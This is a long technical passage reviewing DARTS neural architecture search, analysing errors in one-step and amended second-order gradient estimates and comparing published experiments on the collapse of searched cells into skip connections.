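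The failure at η = 0.1 doesn't carry over to image searches. The threshold depends on the scale of the training loss, so a coefficient that is too small in one problem can be too large in another. Multiplying the training loss by ten leaves w*(α) and the exact gradient unchanged, but it makes the one-step estimate of g2 ten times larger and the amended estimate a hundred times larger.

### When a one-step estimate is safe

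In *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018) derived conditions under which a rough estimate of the gradient still points downhill. They studied bilevel problems in general, with hyperparameters in the role of α, and estimated it by differentiating through only the last few training steps. Differentiating through training steps is called unrolling, and second-order DARTS unrolls one step.

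Their basic guarantee covers even one-step estimates if the inner loss curves upwards everywhere and the training run is long enough, with small enough steps. It also requires that the outer loss does not depend directly on the hyperparameters, and that the mixed second derivative has full column rank, which is possible only with at least as many hyperparameters as weights. DARTS fails these last two conditions because its validation loss depends directly on α and it has far more weights than architecture parameters. Zhang and colleagues restate the guarantee in support of iDARTS but leave out both conditions, so it doesn't establish that their estimate is a descent direction in architecture search.

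A second theorem by Shaban and colleagues allows a direct term, provided that it doesn't strongly oppose the second-order term, which comes from the response of the weights. To show that this condition is necessary, they constructed a counterexample with the inner loss ½(w − λ)² and the outer loss ½w² + ½(λ − λ₀)², where λ is the hyperparameter and λ₀ is a constant. For λ₀ = 2 and a fully trained weight, the direct term is λ − 2 and the second-order term is λ. The example in the DARTS paper has the same two terms, and only the curvature of the inner loss differs. Liu and colleagues thus illustrated their method with nearly the same problem that Shaban and colleagues used to prove that such methods can miss the optimum.

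Shaban and colleagues also tested the effect of a direct term on a problem with two hyperparameters and two weights. Without a direct term, the one-step estimate always pointed downhill and the search converged to an exact stationary point. They then added a penalty on the hyperparameters' distance from a fixed point, which created a direct term. The estimate now sometimes pointed uphill, and the search settled at a worse solution. The error fell quickly as they unrolled more steps.

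Unrolling only the last step did much less harm on larger tasks. In one, half of the 5,000 training labels for a handwritten-digit classifier were wrong, and the hyperparameters set how much each example counted. Test accuracy was 87.50% with one step unrolled and 88.33% with all 100. In another, the hyperparameters set how strongly a group of related image classifiers should resemble one another. On CIFAR-100, the one-step estimate was sometimes more than 90° from the exact gradient, but the final accuracy was 34.37%, compared with 34.70% for the full gradient, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

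Neither of those outer losses has a direct term, which makes both tasks easier than architecture search. A third task, learning to recognise handwritten characters from one example each, does have a direct term. Its gradient estimates were always descent directions, and one-step unrolling reached 95.6% accuracy, against 95.8% for full unrolling. With a direct term, the estimated gradient can point the wrong way, but it doesn't always, and occasional reversals need not ruin a result.

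### The 90° guarantee with two weights

With a single weight, every estimate of g2 has the right sign as long as the training loss curves upwards. Only its size can be wrong. With two or more weights of different curvature, the estimate itself can point the wrong way, as the amended one did in the example with curvatures 1 and 10, despite its 90° guarantee. The one-step estimate kept the correct sign there, but the following problem reverses both:

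$$L_{train}=\tfrac12 w_1^2+2w_2^2+\alpha(w_1+w_2),\qquad L_{val}=w_1-2w_2$$

The training loss has curvature 1 along w₁ and 4 along w₂. Setting its derivatives to zero gives w₁* = −α and w₂* = −α/4, and the validation loss at these weights is −α + α/2 = −α/2. There is no direct term, so the exact gradient is g2 = −0.5 and the search should increase α. The validation loss has no minimum, so the problem tests only the direction of a step.

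When α rises by one, the response of w₁ lowers the validation loss by 1 and the response of w₂ raises it by 0.5. The benefit is larger than the harm only because w₂ moves a quarter as far as w₁. Second-order DARTS leaves out this difference in curvature, so it uses a benefit of 1 and a harm of 2, and its estimate is −ξ(1 − 2) = +ξ. The amended estimate multiplies by the curvature, which raises the harm to 8 and gives −η(1 − 8) = +7η. Both estimates point in the opposite direction to g2.

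Both estimates also have the wrong sign for many other validation losses. If the 2 in the validation loss is replaced by a general number r, the validation gradient becomes (1, −r). The exact g2 changes sign at r = 4, the one-step estimate at r = 1 and the amended estimate at r = 1/4. The one-step estimate therefore has the wrong sign for r between 1 and 4, and the amended estimate for r between 1/4 and 4. If every direction of the validation gradient were equally likely, the one-step estimate would have the wrong sign 17% of the time and the amended estimate 34%.

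The estimate that Bi and colleagues offer as safer therefore fails twice as often. Still assuming random directions, the amended estimate is wrong at least as often as the one-step estimate for any single architecture parameter and any set of positive curvatures. Validation gradients in a trained supernet are not random, so these percentages do not measure how often either estimate fails in practice.

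A slightly better proof could not establish the guarantee either, because some validation gradients violate it. In this problem, the gradient (4, −1) makes the amended estimate exactly zero but not g2. Changing the gradient slightly to (4, −1.1) gives the amended estimate the wrong sign and barely changes g2. With one architecture parameter, there is always a gradient that makes the amended estimate zero but not g2, unless all the directions in which α pushes the weights have the same curvature.

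The Neumann series converges to the right answer, but not steadily. With γ = 0.2, below the limit of 1/4 for this training loss, it gives the following estimates.

| Number of terms | Estimate of g2 | Distance from −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first-order DARTS) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | +0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | +0.12 | 0.62 |
| 3 | +0.008 | 0.508 |
| 4 | −0.091 | 0.409 |
| 10 | −0.393 | 0.107 |

Using one, two or three terms of the series is worse than dropping the second-order term. The first term recovers 80% of the response of w₂ but only 20% of the response of w₁, so it includes most of the harm and misses most of the benefit. Each further term improves the estimate of both responses, but the sign stays wrong until the fourth term is added.

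Even if a search with a crude estimate of g2 does no better than first-order DARTS, the exact term might still have helped.

### When unrolling further makes the estimate worse

Real searches start from untrained weights, and unrolling has other problems in that case. Sanu, Aragón and Bessa (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)*, study software that designs mechanical structures by deciding where to place material. They first tested their method on SMD-1, a standard bilevel problem whose inner solution has a formula, so they could compare estimated gradients with the exact one. They did this at 225 settings of the outer variables, with 100 random starting points of the inner variables for each.

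After a few inner steps, the estimates agreed well with the exact gradient. With more unrolled steps, their direction became less accurate and they grew several orders of magnitude longer than the exact gradient. Sanu and colleagues attribute this to the long products of matrices that unrolling creates, with one matrix per step. A version that leaves the Hessian out of these matrices was steadier.

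This version, which they call "pseudo first-order", keeps the mixed second derivative, which first-order DARTS discards along with the rest of g2. For a single ordinary gradient step, removing the Hessian gives the same result as second-order DARTS.

Over many unrolled steps, the estimate of g2 without the Hessian grows steadily and never converges. In the example from the DARTS paper, with a trained weight and a step size of 0.025, each step adds 5% of the true g2. The estimate is right after 20 steps. After 100, it is five times the true value, and the search would settle at α = 0.333.

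SMD-1 is also a weak test of whether the second-order term matters. With y₁ and y₂ as the outer variables and x₁ and x₂ as the inner ones, its two losses are

$$F=y_1^2+x_1^2+y_2^2+(y_2-\tan x_2)^2,\qquad f=y_1^2+x_1^2+(y_2-\tan x_2)^2$$

In SMD-1, the outer loss F is the inner loss f plus y₂², so any x that minimises f for a given y also minimises F for that y. The derivative of F with respect to x is therefore zero at the inner solution, which makes the second-order term zero too. If first-order DARTS solved the inner problem fully before each update, its gradient would be exact. The errors that Sanu and colleagues measured come from solving the inner problem incompletely and from unstable unrolling, not from ignoring how the inner solution changes with y.

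The problem's inner loss is also harsh. They note that it is convex only when y₂ lies between −√3 and √3, although y₂ can range from −5 to 10. The curvature along x₂ at the inner solution is 2(1 + y₂²)², which is 2 at y₂ = 0 and about 20,000 at y₂ = 10. A supernet's loss may be better or worse behaved than this one.

Sanu and colleagues obtained their best results with one-step estimates for most updates, more steps when progress stalled, and inner variables that carried over from one outer update to the next. In 72 runs, carrying the inner variables over gave faster convergence and lower losses than restarting them each time. DARTS also carries its weights over, so this result supports its basic design. But SMD-1 has a single inner solution for each setting of the outer variables, so it can't reproduce the dependence on earlier values of α that Vicol and colleagues found in problems with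 flat directions.

Long unrolling can give misleading derivatives even on a much easier problem. In *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026) fitted a linear model by gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, and used the penalty's strength as the outer variable. The weights got closer to their solution at every step, but the estimated derivative of the weights with respect to the penalty strength first moved away from its true value and only later came back.

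They attribute this to the distance between the initial weights and the solution. Early training steps take place far from w*, and their derivatives describe the loss there. If each step multiplies the remaining distance by ρ, part of the bound on the derivative error is proportional to kρᵏ⁻¹ after k steps. For ρ = 0.95, this quantity grows until about the twentieth step, then shrinks.

Mehmood and colleagues reduce the error by leaving the early steps out of the derivative, or by starting from the weights of the previous outer update, which are close to the solution. The Neumann series in iDARTS avoids the early steps by using only the final weights, but those weights still need to be near w*. A long unrolled derivative in architecture search therefore isn't necessarily closer to the exact gradient than a short one.

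### From one parameter to a supernet

None of the three worked problems contains a skip connection or any choice between operations. In the example of Bi and colleagues, α diverges to plus infinity if it starts at 1 and to minus infinity if it starts at −1. An error in the gradient therefore doesn't by itself explain why long searches end in skip connections.

The validation loss also behaves differently. In the runaway it eventually grows without limit, which anyone monitoring it would notice, whereas in the long image searches the supernet's validation accuracy kept rising. Bi and colleagues argue that improving weights can hide the damage from a wrong α, but their small problem shows this only during the first part of the run.

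Algebra on one or two weights can't determine whether g2 also opposes and outweighs g1 in a supernet.

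## What happens when searches run long, with and without the estimated term

Second-order DARTS differs from first-order DARTS only in including the one-step estimate of g2. The estimate seems to help a little after the usual 50 epochs, but both versions collapse in longer searches.

### The original comparison at 50 epochs

Liu and colleagues compared the two versions on CIFAR-10 and on Penn Treebank, a standard English text dataset for testing language models. On Penn Treebank, the search designs a recurrent cell, which processes text one word at a time. The score is perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better.

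| Search method | CIFAR-10 test error | Penn Treebank test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 3.29 ± 0.15% | 59.4 |
| First-order DARTS | 3.00 ± 0.14% | 57.6 |
| Second-order DARTS | 2.76 ± 0.09% | 55.7 |

Each DARTS figure describes a single cell. Liu and colleagues ran the search four times with different random seeds, trained the four resulting cells briefly, and kept the one with the best validation score. They then retrained that cell repeatedly from new random weights, ten times for their full model. The ± figures measure how much the error varies when the same cell is retrained, not how much it varies between searches.

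That second kind of variation is larger. In *Fair DARTS*, Chu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) retrained cells from separate DARTS searches, using the original search space without the zero operation, and found an average error of 3.24% with a standard deviation of 0.32 percentage points. The two versions of DARTS differ by 0.24 points on CIFAR-10. If the errors of separate searches follow a bell curve with the spread found in *Fair DARTS*, the best of four has an error about 0.33 points below the average, and the best results from two sets of four searches by the same method would differ by at least 0.24 points a little less than half the time. The CIFAR-10 gap is therefore weak evidence that the estimate helps.

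The length of retraining matters about as much. *DARTS+* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) lists an error of 3.00% for first-order DARTS and reports 2.72% for its own reimplementation, which retrains for 2,000 epochs instead of 600.

The gap on Penn Treebank is harder to dismiss, because most of it remained when Bi and colleagues repeated the second-order search. They got a perplexity of 56.3, which is 0.6 worse than the original result but still 1.3 better than the first-order one. However, Liu and colleagues warn that recurrent searches are sensitive to the random seed. The recurrent search also chooses mainly among activation functions, such as the sigmoid, so we can learn little from it about whether the estimate keeps skip connections out of an image classifier.

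### How soon skip connections accumulate

The 50-epoch limit ends the search while the architecture is still changing. Chu and colleagues ran DARTS four times on CIFAR-10 and counted the skip connections among the eight operations that each cell would keep. The count started to climb after about 20 epochs and reached five of eight in the worst case.

At the end of these searches, many choices between operations were still close. The mixing weights of the seven candidates ranged from about 0.1 to 0.3. On one edge of a reduction cell, the leading operation had a weight of 0.176 and the runner-up 0.174. A slightly longer or shorter search could easily have produced a different cell.

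Skip connections accumulate on other datasets too, often sooner. The searches by Liang and colleagues reached their limit of two skip connections at about epoch 35 on CIFAR-10, epoch 18 on CIFAR-100 and epoch 10 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 training images in 200 classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images as CIFAR-10, so more updates per epoch can't explain why the search on CIFAR-100 reached the limit in half as many epochs.

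DARTS found a network with 2.1 million parameters and 46.1% error when it searched directly on Tiny-ImageNet. A cell it had found on CIFAR-10 gave 30.4% error on the same images, with 3.8 million parameters. Liang and colleagues also tried different learning rates, different splits of the data, and dropout on the skip connections, which randomly switches them off during training. These changes delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

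Chu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a different search space, where DARTS chooses one operation for each of 19 layers and searches directly on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. DARTS chose a skip connection for 11 of the layers, and the resulting network was 66.4% accurate. Their own variant of DARTS reached 75.6% in that space.

### Both versions after 200 epochs

Bi and colleagues ran 200-epoch searches with a batch size of 96, so each search updated α about 52,000 times, compared with about 19,500 in the standard search. In a typical first-order run, the supernet's validation accuracy rose from 88.82% at epoch 50 to 91.06% at epoch 200. Over the same period, the accuracy of the chosen architecture after retraining fell from 97.00% to 93.82%.

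The supernet's accuracy is a poor measure of the architecture's quality because most of that accuracy comes from the network weights. Bi and colleagues left α at its starting values and trained only the weights for 50 epochs. The supernet still reached 88.28%, about half a percentage point lower than when α was also trained. Gains from training the weights can therefore easily hide a small loss from a worsening α.

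They then compared the two versions after 200 epochs:

| Search method | Test error | Parameters (millions) | Operations with trainable weights in the normal cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 3.29% | 3.2 | Not given |
| First-order DARTS | 6.18% | 1.4 | 0 |
| Second-order DARTS | 5.15% | 1.5 | 0 |

This is the most informative comparison of the two versions in the original search space. Both ended in a normal cell of skip connections and did worse than random search. Bi and colleagues took the random-search figure of 3.29% from Liu and colleagues, who had picked the best of 24 random cells. An ordinary random cell would probably do somewhat worse, but that is unlikely to account for gaps of two and three percentage points.

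Second-order DARTS had an error about one point lower, but Bi and colleagues give a single figure for each version, with no measure of spread. Neither normal cell contains an operation with trainable weights, so convolutions there can't explain the difference. It could come from the reduction cells, the way the skip connections link the nodes, or chance.

Bi and colleagues report that all their trials of the original DARTS, up to 100 of them, converged to architectures of skip connections. If there were 100 independent trials, the chance of a trial ending differently is probably below 3%. They don't say how many of the trials were second-order, but they describe the same failure in several runs of both the first-order and second-order versions.

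Bi and colleagues report that second-order DARTS reached a lower supernet validation accuracy than first-order DARTS, which averaged 90.5% in a typical search. They give no figure for the second-order version. The result suggests that the one-step estimate does not make the architecture gradient much more accurate, because a much more accurate gradient should help the search lower the validation loss.

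These results show that switching from first-order to second-order DARTS doesn't prevent the collapse, but g2 may still matter. Along a direction with curvature 1, the one-step estimate recovers at most 2.5% of the true correction, and almost none late in the search. Second-order DARTS should therefore collapse whether the cause is the missing correction or something else. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because no version in it has an accurate g2.

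### Repeated searches on NAS-Bench-201

On NAS-Bench-201, Dong and Yang ran 50-epoch searches with and without the estimated term, three times each under two treatments of batch normalisation. All twelve searches ended in the all-skip cell, which has a test accuracy of 54.30% on CIFAR-10. Random search without shared weights averaged 93.70%.

The one-step estimate delayed this outcome. First-order DARTS drifted gradually towards the all-skip cell, and second-order DARTS reached the same cell after more epochs. The delay was longer when batch normalisation used only the statistics of the current batch. The delay is consistent with the estimate recovering a small part of a correction that matters, but it could also come from the trial step, which brings the weights slightly closer to w*. Second-order searches took about three times as long to run.

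In *NATS-Bench*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison in the same search space with better settings and 100 epochs, again with three runs per version. On CIFAR-10, first-order DARTS averaged 59.84% test accuracy and second-order DARTS averaged 65.38%, each with a spread of 7.84.

The second-order version's 5.5-point advantage probably comes from a single search. The published averages and spreads match if two of the three first-order runs and one of the three second-order runs ended in the all-skip cell at 54.30%, and the rest ended in a cell at 70.92%. In that case, the two versions found the same two cells and differed in one run out of three, which could easily be chance. Even the better cell is about 23 points below the average for random search.

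The advantage disappears on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-100, the chosen architectures had an average validation accuracy of 61.08% with first-order DARTS and 59.48% with second-order DARTS. On ImageNet-16-120, a reduced version of ImageNet with 120 classes, the figures were 38.07% and 37.56%. These differences are well within the spread between runs. Both versions did relatively well on these datasets, but random search did better, at 71.46% and 45.03%.

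*NATS-Bench* attributes the better results on these datasets to their larger amount of search data, which it says reduces the error in the architecture gradient. In the benchmark's standard splits, CIFAR-100 has twice as many training images as CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-16-120 has about six times as many as CIFAR-10. More training images should bring the best weights for the training set closer to the best weights for the validation set, which makes g2 smaller. But more data also reduces overfitting in general, so other explanations fit the result equally well. The result also contrasts with Liang and colleagues' searches in the original space, where skip connections accumulated sooner on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

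The choice of images can matter more than the version of DARTS. *Less is More* (2022) ran both versions on subsets of a dataset and found similar results. With randomly selected images, second-order DARTS ended in the skip-only cell at every subset size. With images selected by their loss values, the resulting architectures beat those from the full dataset by up to 22 percentage points.

### The same cell without an architecture gradient

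Dong and Yang also tested ENAS, an earlier search method that uses a controller network. ENAS shares weights among architectures, as DARTS does, but it has no mixture of operations and doesn't differentiate the validation loss with respect to α. Under one of the two treatments of batch normalisation, its average accuracy matched that of the all-skip cell on all three datasets, with no variation between runs.

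This kind of collapse can therefore happen without the architecture gradient. However, the result doesn't rule out the missing response of the weights as a cause, because ENAS also ignores how the shared weights would adapt if the search favoured a proposed architecture. It rates each proposal with the current weights.

With the improved settings in *NATS-Bench*, ENAS reached 93.76% on CIFAR-10, close to the best in the search space. DARTS improved much less. Poor settings may therefore explain most of ENAS's failure on this benchmark, but they don't explain all of DARTS's failure.

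### Long searches without skip connections

Collapse is common, but the outcome also depends on the supernet. In the benchmark suite of *confopt* (2025), plain DARTS ranked first of seven methods in a deep supernet and last in a wide one with the same candidate operations.

In *NAS-Bench-1Shot1*, Zela, Siems and Hutter (2020) studied three search spaces whose candidate operations are a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution and max pooling, with no skip connections. A 1×1 convolution precedes every operation, so even max pooling comes with trainable weights. They measured test regret, the gap between the error of the chosen architecture and the lowest error available in the space.

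DARTS does well in these spaces at the usual search length. *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021) reports strong results in all three, but skip-only cells on NAS-Bench-201. With default settings and 50 epochs, Zela, Siems and Hutter found an average regret of about 1.2 percentage points in the first space and 0.9 in the second, over six searches in each.

They then ran first-order and second-order DARTS for 200 epochs in all three spaces, and the test regret diverged. Long searches can therefore go wrong even when there is no skip connection to choose. An accumulating error in the architecture gradient could explain this deterioration, as could overfitting of α to the validation data, but a special advantage of skip connections cannot.

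## Experiments that amend the second-order term

Second-order DARTS recovers so little of g2 that we can't tell from its failure in long searches whether the missing term matters. A better test is to restore more of the term and see whether the search still collapses. Bi and colleagues ran the most direct such test with Amended-DARTS, which keeps the direct term and adds an estimate of g2 that replaces H⁻¹ with ηH. Their proof that the estimate stays within 90° of g2 fails, so the evidence for the method comes from its search results.

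### Computing the amended term

Amended-DARTS applies the finite-difference approximation from second-order DARTS twice. With v as the validation gradient with respect to the weights, and ε set as in second-order DARTS, one update of α works as follows:

1. Compute the gradients of the validation loss with respect to α, which gives g1, and with respect to the weights, which gives v.
2. Shift the weights to w + εv and w − εv, and compute the training gradient with respect to the weights at each. The difference between these gradients, d, is approximately 2εHv.
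3. Shift the original weights to w + d/2 and w − d/2, and compute the training loss's gradient with respect to α at each.
4. Combine these two gradients into the estimate below, and add it to g1.

$$g_2'\approx-\eta\,\frac{\nabla_\alpha L_{train}(w+d/2,\,\alpha)-\nabla_\alpha L_{train}(w-d/2,\,\alpha)}{2\varepsilon}$$

This takes five forward and backward passes, one more than second-order DARTS. Bi and colleagues put the time at about 0.02 GPU-days per epoch, so a 500-epoch search takes about ten GPU-days.

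Amended-DARTS evaluates every derivative at the current weights instead of w*. Bi and colleagues argue that using H is safer than using its inverse at these weights, because the inverse is only guaranteed to exist at w*. This defence is reasonable because the inverse greatly amplifies errors along nearly flat directions of the training loss. But H almost removes those directions from the estimate, so Amended-DARTS may leave out much of the response it is meant to restore.

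### Varying the size of the term

Bi and colleagues ran 500-epoch searches in the original space with different values of η. With batches of 96 images, each search made about 130,000 updates to α, more than six times as many as a standard search.

| η | What fills the normal cell | Test error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | Skip connections | 6.18% |
| 0.1 | A mixture that includes convolutions | 3.08% |
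| 1 | Average pooling | 7.16% |

Raising η from 0.001 to 0.01 delayed the collapse considerably but didn't prevent it. We would expect a gradual effect like this if the missing term drives the collapse. The delay is weak evidence by itself, because dropout on the skip connections also delayed the collapse in the searches by Liang and colleagues.

The result at η = 0.1 is stronger, because the search seems to have settled, not just slowed down. Each operation it kept had at least half of the mixing weight on its edge, and most of these weights were still growing. The best architecture barely changed after about 100 epochs. In the long first-order searches, by contrast, the zero operation held nearly all of the weight, and skip connections were selected with only a few per cent.

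At η = 1 the amended term overwhelms the direct term, and average pooling takes over. This is also a collapse, because average pooling has no trainable weights either, and the resulting cell has a higher error than the skip-connection cell. Bi and colleagues suggest that a large amended term acts like regularisation and favours pooling because pooling smooths the feature maps. They offer no similar explanation for the skip connections, but their experiment shows that the operation that takes over depends on the gradient the search follows.

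Along a direction with curvature λ, the amended term recovers ηλ² times the missing correction, which could explain why only a middle value of η works. If the directions that matter most had a curvature of about 3.2, the term would recover about 10% of the correction at η = 0.01, all of it at η = 0.1 and ten times the correction at η = 1. A real supernet has a wide range of curvatures, so no single η can be right for all of them.

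However, ordinary regularisation can show the same pattern. Bi and colleagues reproduce results from Zela and colleagues, who added dropout to searches in the S3 space. The average error over three searches was 4.12% without dropout, 3.21% and 3.20% at rates of 0.2 and 0.4, and 4.03% at 0.6. We therefore can't tell from the η experiment whether the amended term works by correcting the gradient or by regularising the search. Adding a term of the same size that is unrelated to g2 would help separate these explanations.

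The range of good values is also uncertain, because the nearest values that failed are ten times smaller and ten times larger than the one that works. Reassuringly, Bi and colleagues kept η = 0.1 without retuning it in their later experiments, which covered other search spaces.

### Matching the search to the retraining

Bi and colleagues made a second change, unrelated to g2. DARTS searches with a narrow, lightly regularised network and then retrains a wider one with stronger regularisation. They argue that an architecture chosen under one set of conditions may not be the best under another, so they used the same settings in both stages. Their search network had 36 basic channels instead of 16, and it used dropout, an extra classifier partway through, and Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image.

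Their comparison in the original search space can be arranged as a two-by-two experiment. Each entry gives the test error and how many of the normal cell's eight operations have trainable weights.

| | Original search settings | Matched settings |
|---|---|---|
| Without the amended term | 6.18%, none | 3.15%, six |
| With the amended term | 3.08%, five | 2.71%, seven |

The amended term, which restores part of g2, prevented the collapse on its own, and so did matching the settings. The amended term lowered the error by 3.10 percentage points under the original settings, but by only 0.44 points under the matched ones. Matching the settings lowered it by 3.03 points without the amended term and by 0.37 points with it. The two changes therefore largely substitute for each other.

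The missing term may still be harmful. Stronger regularisation and more training data should both make g2 smaller, so matching the settings might work partly by shrinking the missing term. It is equally possible that both changes work by reducing overfitting.

Bi and colleagues describe all four searches as 200 epochs long, but the 3.08% cell came from the 500-epoch run. This difference favours the amended term, because it prevented collapse over a longer search. The search with matched settings alone might still have collapsed if it had run past 200 epochs.

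Bi and colleagues raise the same doubt about PC-DARTS, a variant that passes only a quarter of the channels through the candidate operations. It also reached an error of 3.15% after 200 epochs without an amended term. They attribute this partly to its edge weighting and partly to its slower convergence, which means it may not have had time to collapse completely. P-DARTS, a variant that deepens the supernet in stages, ended in skip connections after 200 epochs, with an error of 5.38%.

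A bigger problem is that the results for each change alone seem to rest on one search each and come without a measure of spread. The difference between 3.08% and 3.15% is far smaller than the usual spread between separate DARTS searches, so it isn't evidence of a real difference, and the further gain from combining the changes could be partly luck. The drop of about three points from 6.18% is too large to dismiss as chance, especially since long first-order searches collapsed so consistently.

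The evidence for the full method is much stronger. Three searches in the original space produced cells with errors of 2.71%, 2.82% and 2.74%, each averaged over three retrainings. Bi and colleagues list 22 searches across all their search spaces, with average errors of 2.55% to 2.82% and 2.8 to 3.8 million parameters. None collapsed. These results show that the combination is reliable, but they can't show how much of this is due to the amended term.

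### A deeper search space and ImageNet

In another experiment, Bi and colleagues searched a supernet with 20 cells, the same depth as the final network, and let each cell have its own design. Memory limits allowed only two candidate operations on each edge, a skip connection and a 3×3 separable convolution, but the space still contains about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ architectures.

With the amended term, the search found a network with 2.60% error on CIFAR-10. Without it, DARTS filled most of the later cells with skip connections, and the error was 0.25 points higher. The best randomly chosen network had an error 0.29 points higher than the first network's. Both gaps are small given that the first network's error varied by 0.15 points between retrainings.

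The gaps were larger when Bi and colleagues retrained the same architectures on ImageNet. The architecture found with the amended term had an error of 24.3%. The random one was 0.8 points worse, and the one DARTS found without the amended term was 1.7 points worse. Eight architectures found with the amended term all had errors between 24.3% and 24.7%, well below the DARTS result.

This comparison is the best evidence that the amended term has an effect beyond that of matching the search network to the final one. The search network already had the final network's depth, yet DARTS without the term still did worse than random search. But the comparison seems to include only one search without the term, and skip connections filled only part of the network.

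### The dispute over discretisation

Zela and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to discretisation, the last step of the search. They found that this step does more damage when the validation loss curves sharply around the final α. On this account, the mixture might be good even though the architecture extracted from it is bad.

Bi and colleagues tested this by skipping discretisation and retraining the supernet with its mixtures of operations intact. The error was 7.4% without the amended term and 5.4% with it. The search without the term had therefore found a worse mixture, so discretisation can't be the whole explanation. The test doesn't rule out overfitting, because an α that had overfitted the validation images could also give a poor mixture after retraining.

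The supernet's validation accuracy is more informative about overfitting. It averaged 90.5% with first-order DARTS and 91.5% with the amended term, even though first-order DARTS uses the validation images to choose α. We would expect first-order DARTS to have the higher accuracy if the main difference were that it had overfitted α to those images. The result suggests that first-order DARTS fails partly because it optimises α poorly, as it would if its gradient were wrong.

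One percentage point is a substantial gain here, because training α had added only about half a point during the first 50 epochs. The comparison is valid only if both supernets had the same width and regularisation. One typical first-order search reached 91.06% by epoch 200, so the gap may be smaller at the end of a long search.

Bi and colleagues accept that removing edges after the search does harm, but write that inaccurate gradients are a cause "which seems more important". Their results don't clearly support this ranking. Matching the settings reduced the error about as much as adding the amended term. In one of their cells, removing a single skip connection raised the error from 2.71% to 3.36%, a larger change than the 0.44-point reduction from adding the amended term to the matched settings. This also shows that a good cell can depend on a skip connection.

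Zela and colleagues used second-order DARTS in all their experiments, so their searches collapsed with the one-step estimate in place. In the S3 space, three searches by Bi and colleagues had an average error of 2.69%, lower than the 3.20% that Zela and colleagues got with their best dropout rate. This difference can't be credited to the amended term alone, because Bi and colleagues took the dropout results from the earlier paper instead of repeating those searches, and their own searches also benefited from matched settings.

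### Later assessments

Independent replication would settle some of these doubts, but later comparisons don't necessarily provide it. In *ZARTS*, Wang, Guo and colleagues used the 200-epoch test for their own method and copied the 2.71 ± 0.09% result for Amended-DARTS. They listed it alongside averages over four independent searches, although it comes from three retrainings of one cell, so the ± figure understates how much separate searches could differ.

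*Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a survey that shares several authors with the Amended-DARTS paper, still names the crude treatment of H⁻¹ as the major reason for the collapse, but acknowledges that replacing H⁻¹ with H doesn't remove the error completely. It lists three other reasons a well-trained supernet can produce a poor architecture: poor local optima in the joint training of α and w, discretisation, and differences between the search and retraining settings.

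By July 2020, some of the same researchers had stopped trying to correct the bilevel gradient. In *GOLD-NAS*, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2020) fitted α and the network weights to the same images, which makes g2 zero once the weights are fully trained.

Their search in the original DARTS space still produced a cell with an error of 3.54%, worse than the 3.29% from random search. They attributed this mainly to overfitting. Adding data augmentation to the search, without changing the retraining, lowered the error to 2.80 ± 0.06%, about as good as the original second-order DARTS result. A search can therefore do badly even when g2 is not the problem, and regularisation can be enough to fix it. But 3.54% is far below the collapsed cell's 6.18%, so this experiment explains an ordinary poor result better than it explains why skip connections come to dominate a cell.

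## Experiments that estimate the trained weights more fully

Amended-DARTS changes the estimate of g2 but still works with half-trained weights. Two later methods, iDARTS and ZARTS, also train the weights for longer before each update of α, so they address both errors in the DARTS gradient. Neither collapsed to skip connections in its published tests, but each changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change is responsible.

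### Several training steps and a longer series

Each round of iDARTS, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, works as follows:

1. Hold α fixed and train the weights for T steps on batches of training images.
2. Take a batch of validation images and compute the gradients of the validation loss with respect to α and to the weights. Call the gradient for the weights V₀.
3. Multiply V₀ by I − γH to get V₁, multiply V₁ by the same matrix to get V₂, and continue up to V_K. A batch of training images supplies the products with H.
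4. Add up V₀ to V_K, and put the sum where second-order DARTS has the validation gradient in its finite-difference step.
5. Multiply the result by γ, subtract it from the direct term, and move α one step.

Setting K = 0 leaves only V₀, which gives the DARTS estimate. Zhang and colleagues mainly use T = 4 and K = 2. If each product with H requires two forward and backward passes, a round takes 11 passes, compared with five for second-order DARTS.

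Their error bound for the truncated series, which is proportional to (1 − γμ)ᴷ⁺¹/μ, assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, with a curvature of at least μ in every direction around w*. Even where that holds, the bound is very weak at the settings they chose. With γ = 0.01, K = 2 and μ = 1, it is 97% as large as the bound for leaving out g2 altogether.

According to a second theorem, the search converges, on average, to a stationary point. The theorem assumes that the training losses of different batches differ only by a linear function, so that every batch has the same H. This isn't true of a real classifier, where the curvature depends on the images in the batch. Convergence also wouldn't rule out collapse, because a cell full of skip connections could be a stationary point.

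### How much the extra terms contribute

The most useful experiment in *iDARTS* varies T and K separately on NAS-Bench-201. The third column below, calculated for this report from the Neumann formula, gives the share of the true correction that each setting recovers along a direction with curvature 1.

| Training steps, T | K | Share recovered | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | ImageNet-16-120 test accuracy |
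|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DARTS) | 0 | 1% to 2.5% | 54.30% | 16.32% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0% | 89.67 ± 1.31% | 36.11 ± 5.77% |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0% | 90.36 ± 1.79% | 32.42 ± 1.54% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.0% | 92.44 ± 1.14% | 36.61 ± 7.47% |
| 4 | 2 | 3.0% | 93.58 ± 0.32% | 40.89 ± 0.68% |
| 4 | 3 | 3.9% | 92.29 ± 0.26% | 42.26 ± 0.41% |

Training the weights for four steps (T = 4) instead of one raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy from that of the all-skip cell to 90.36%, with no extra terms in the series (K = 0). How fully the weights are trained therefore seems to matter a great deal on this benchmark. But the K = 0 setting still includes the one-step estimate of the second-order term. A search with T = 4 and no second-order term would show whether longer training is enough, and the table doesn't include one.

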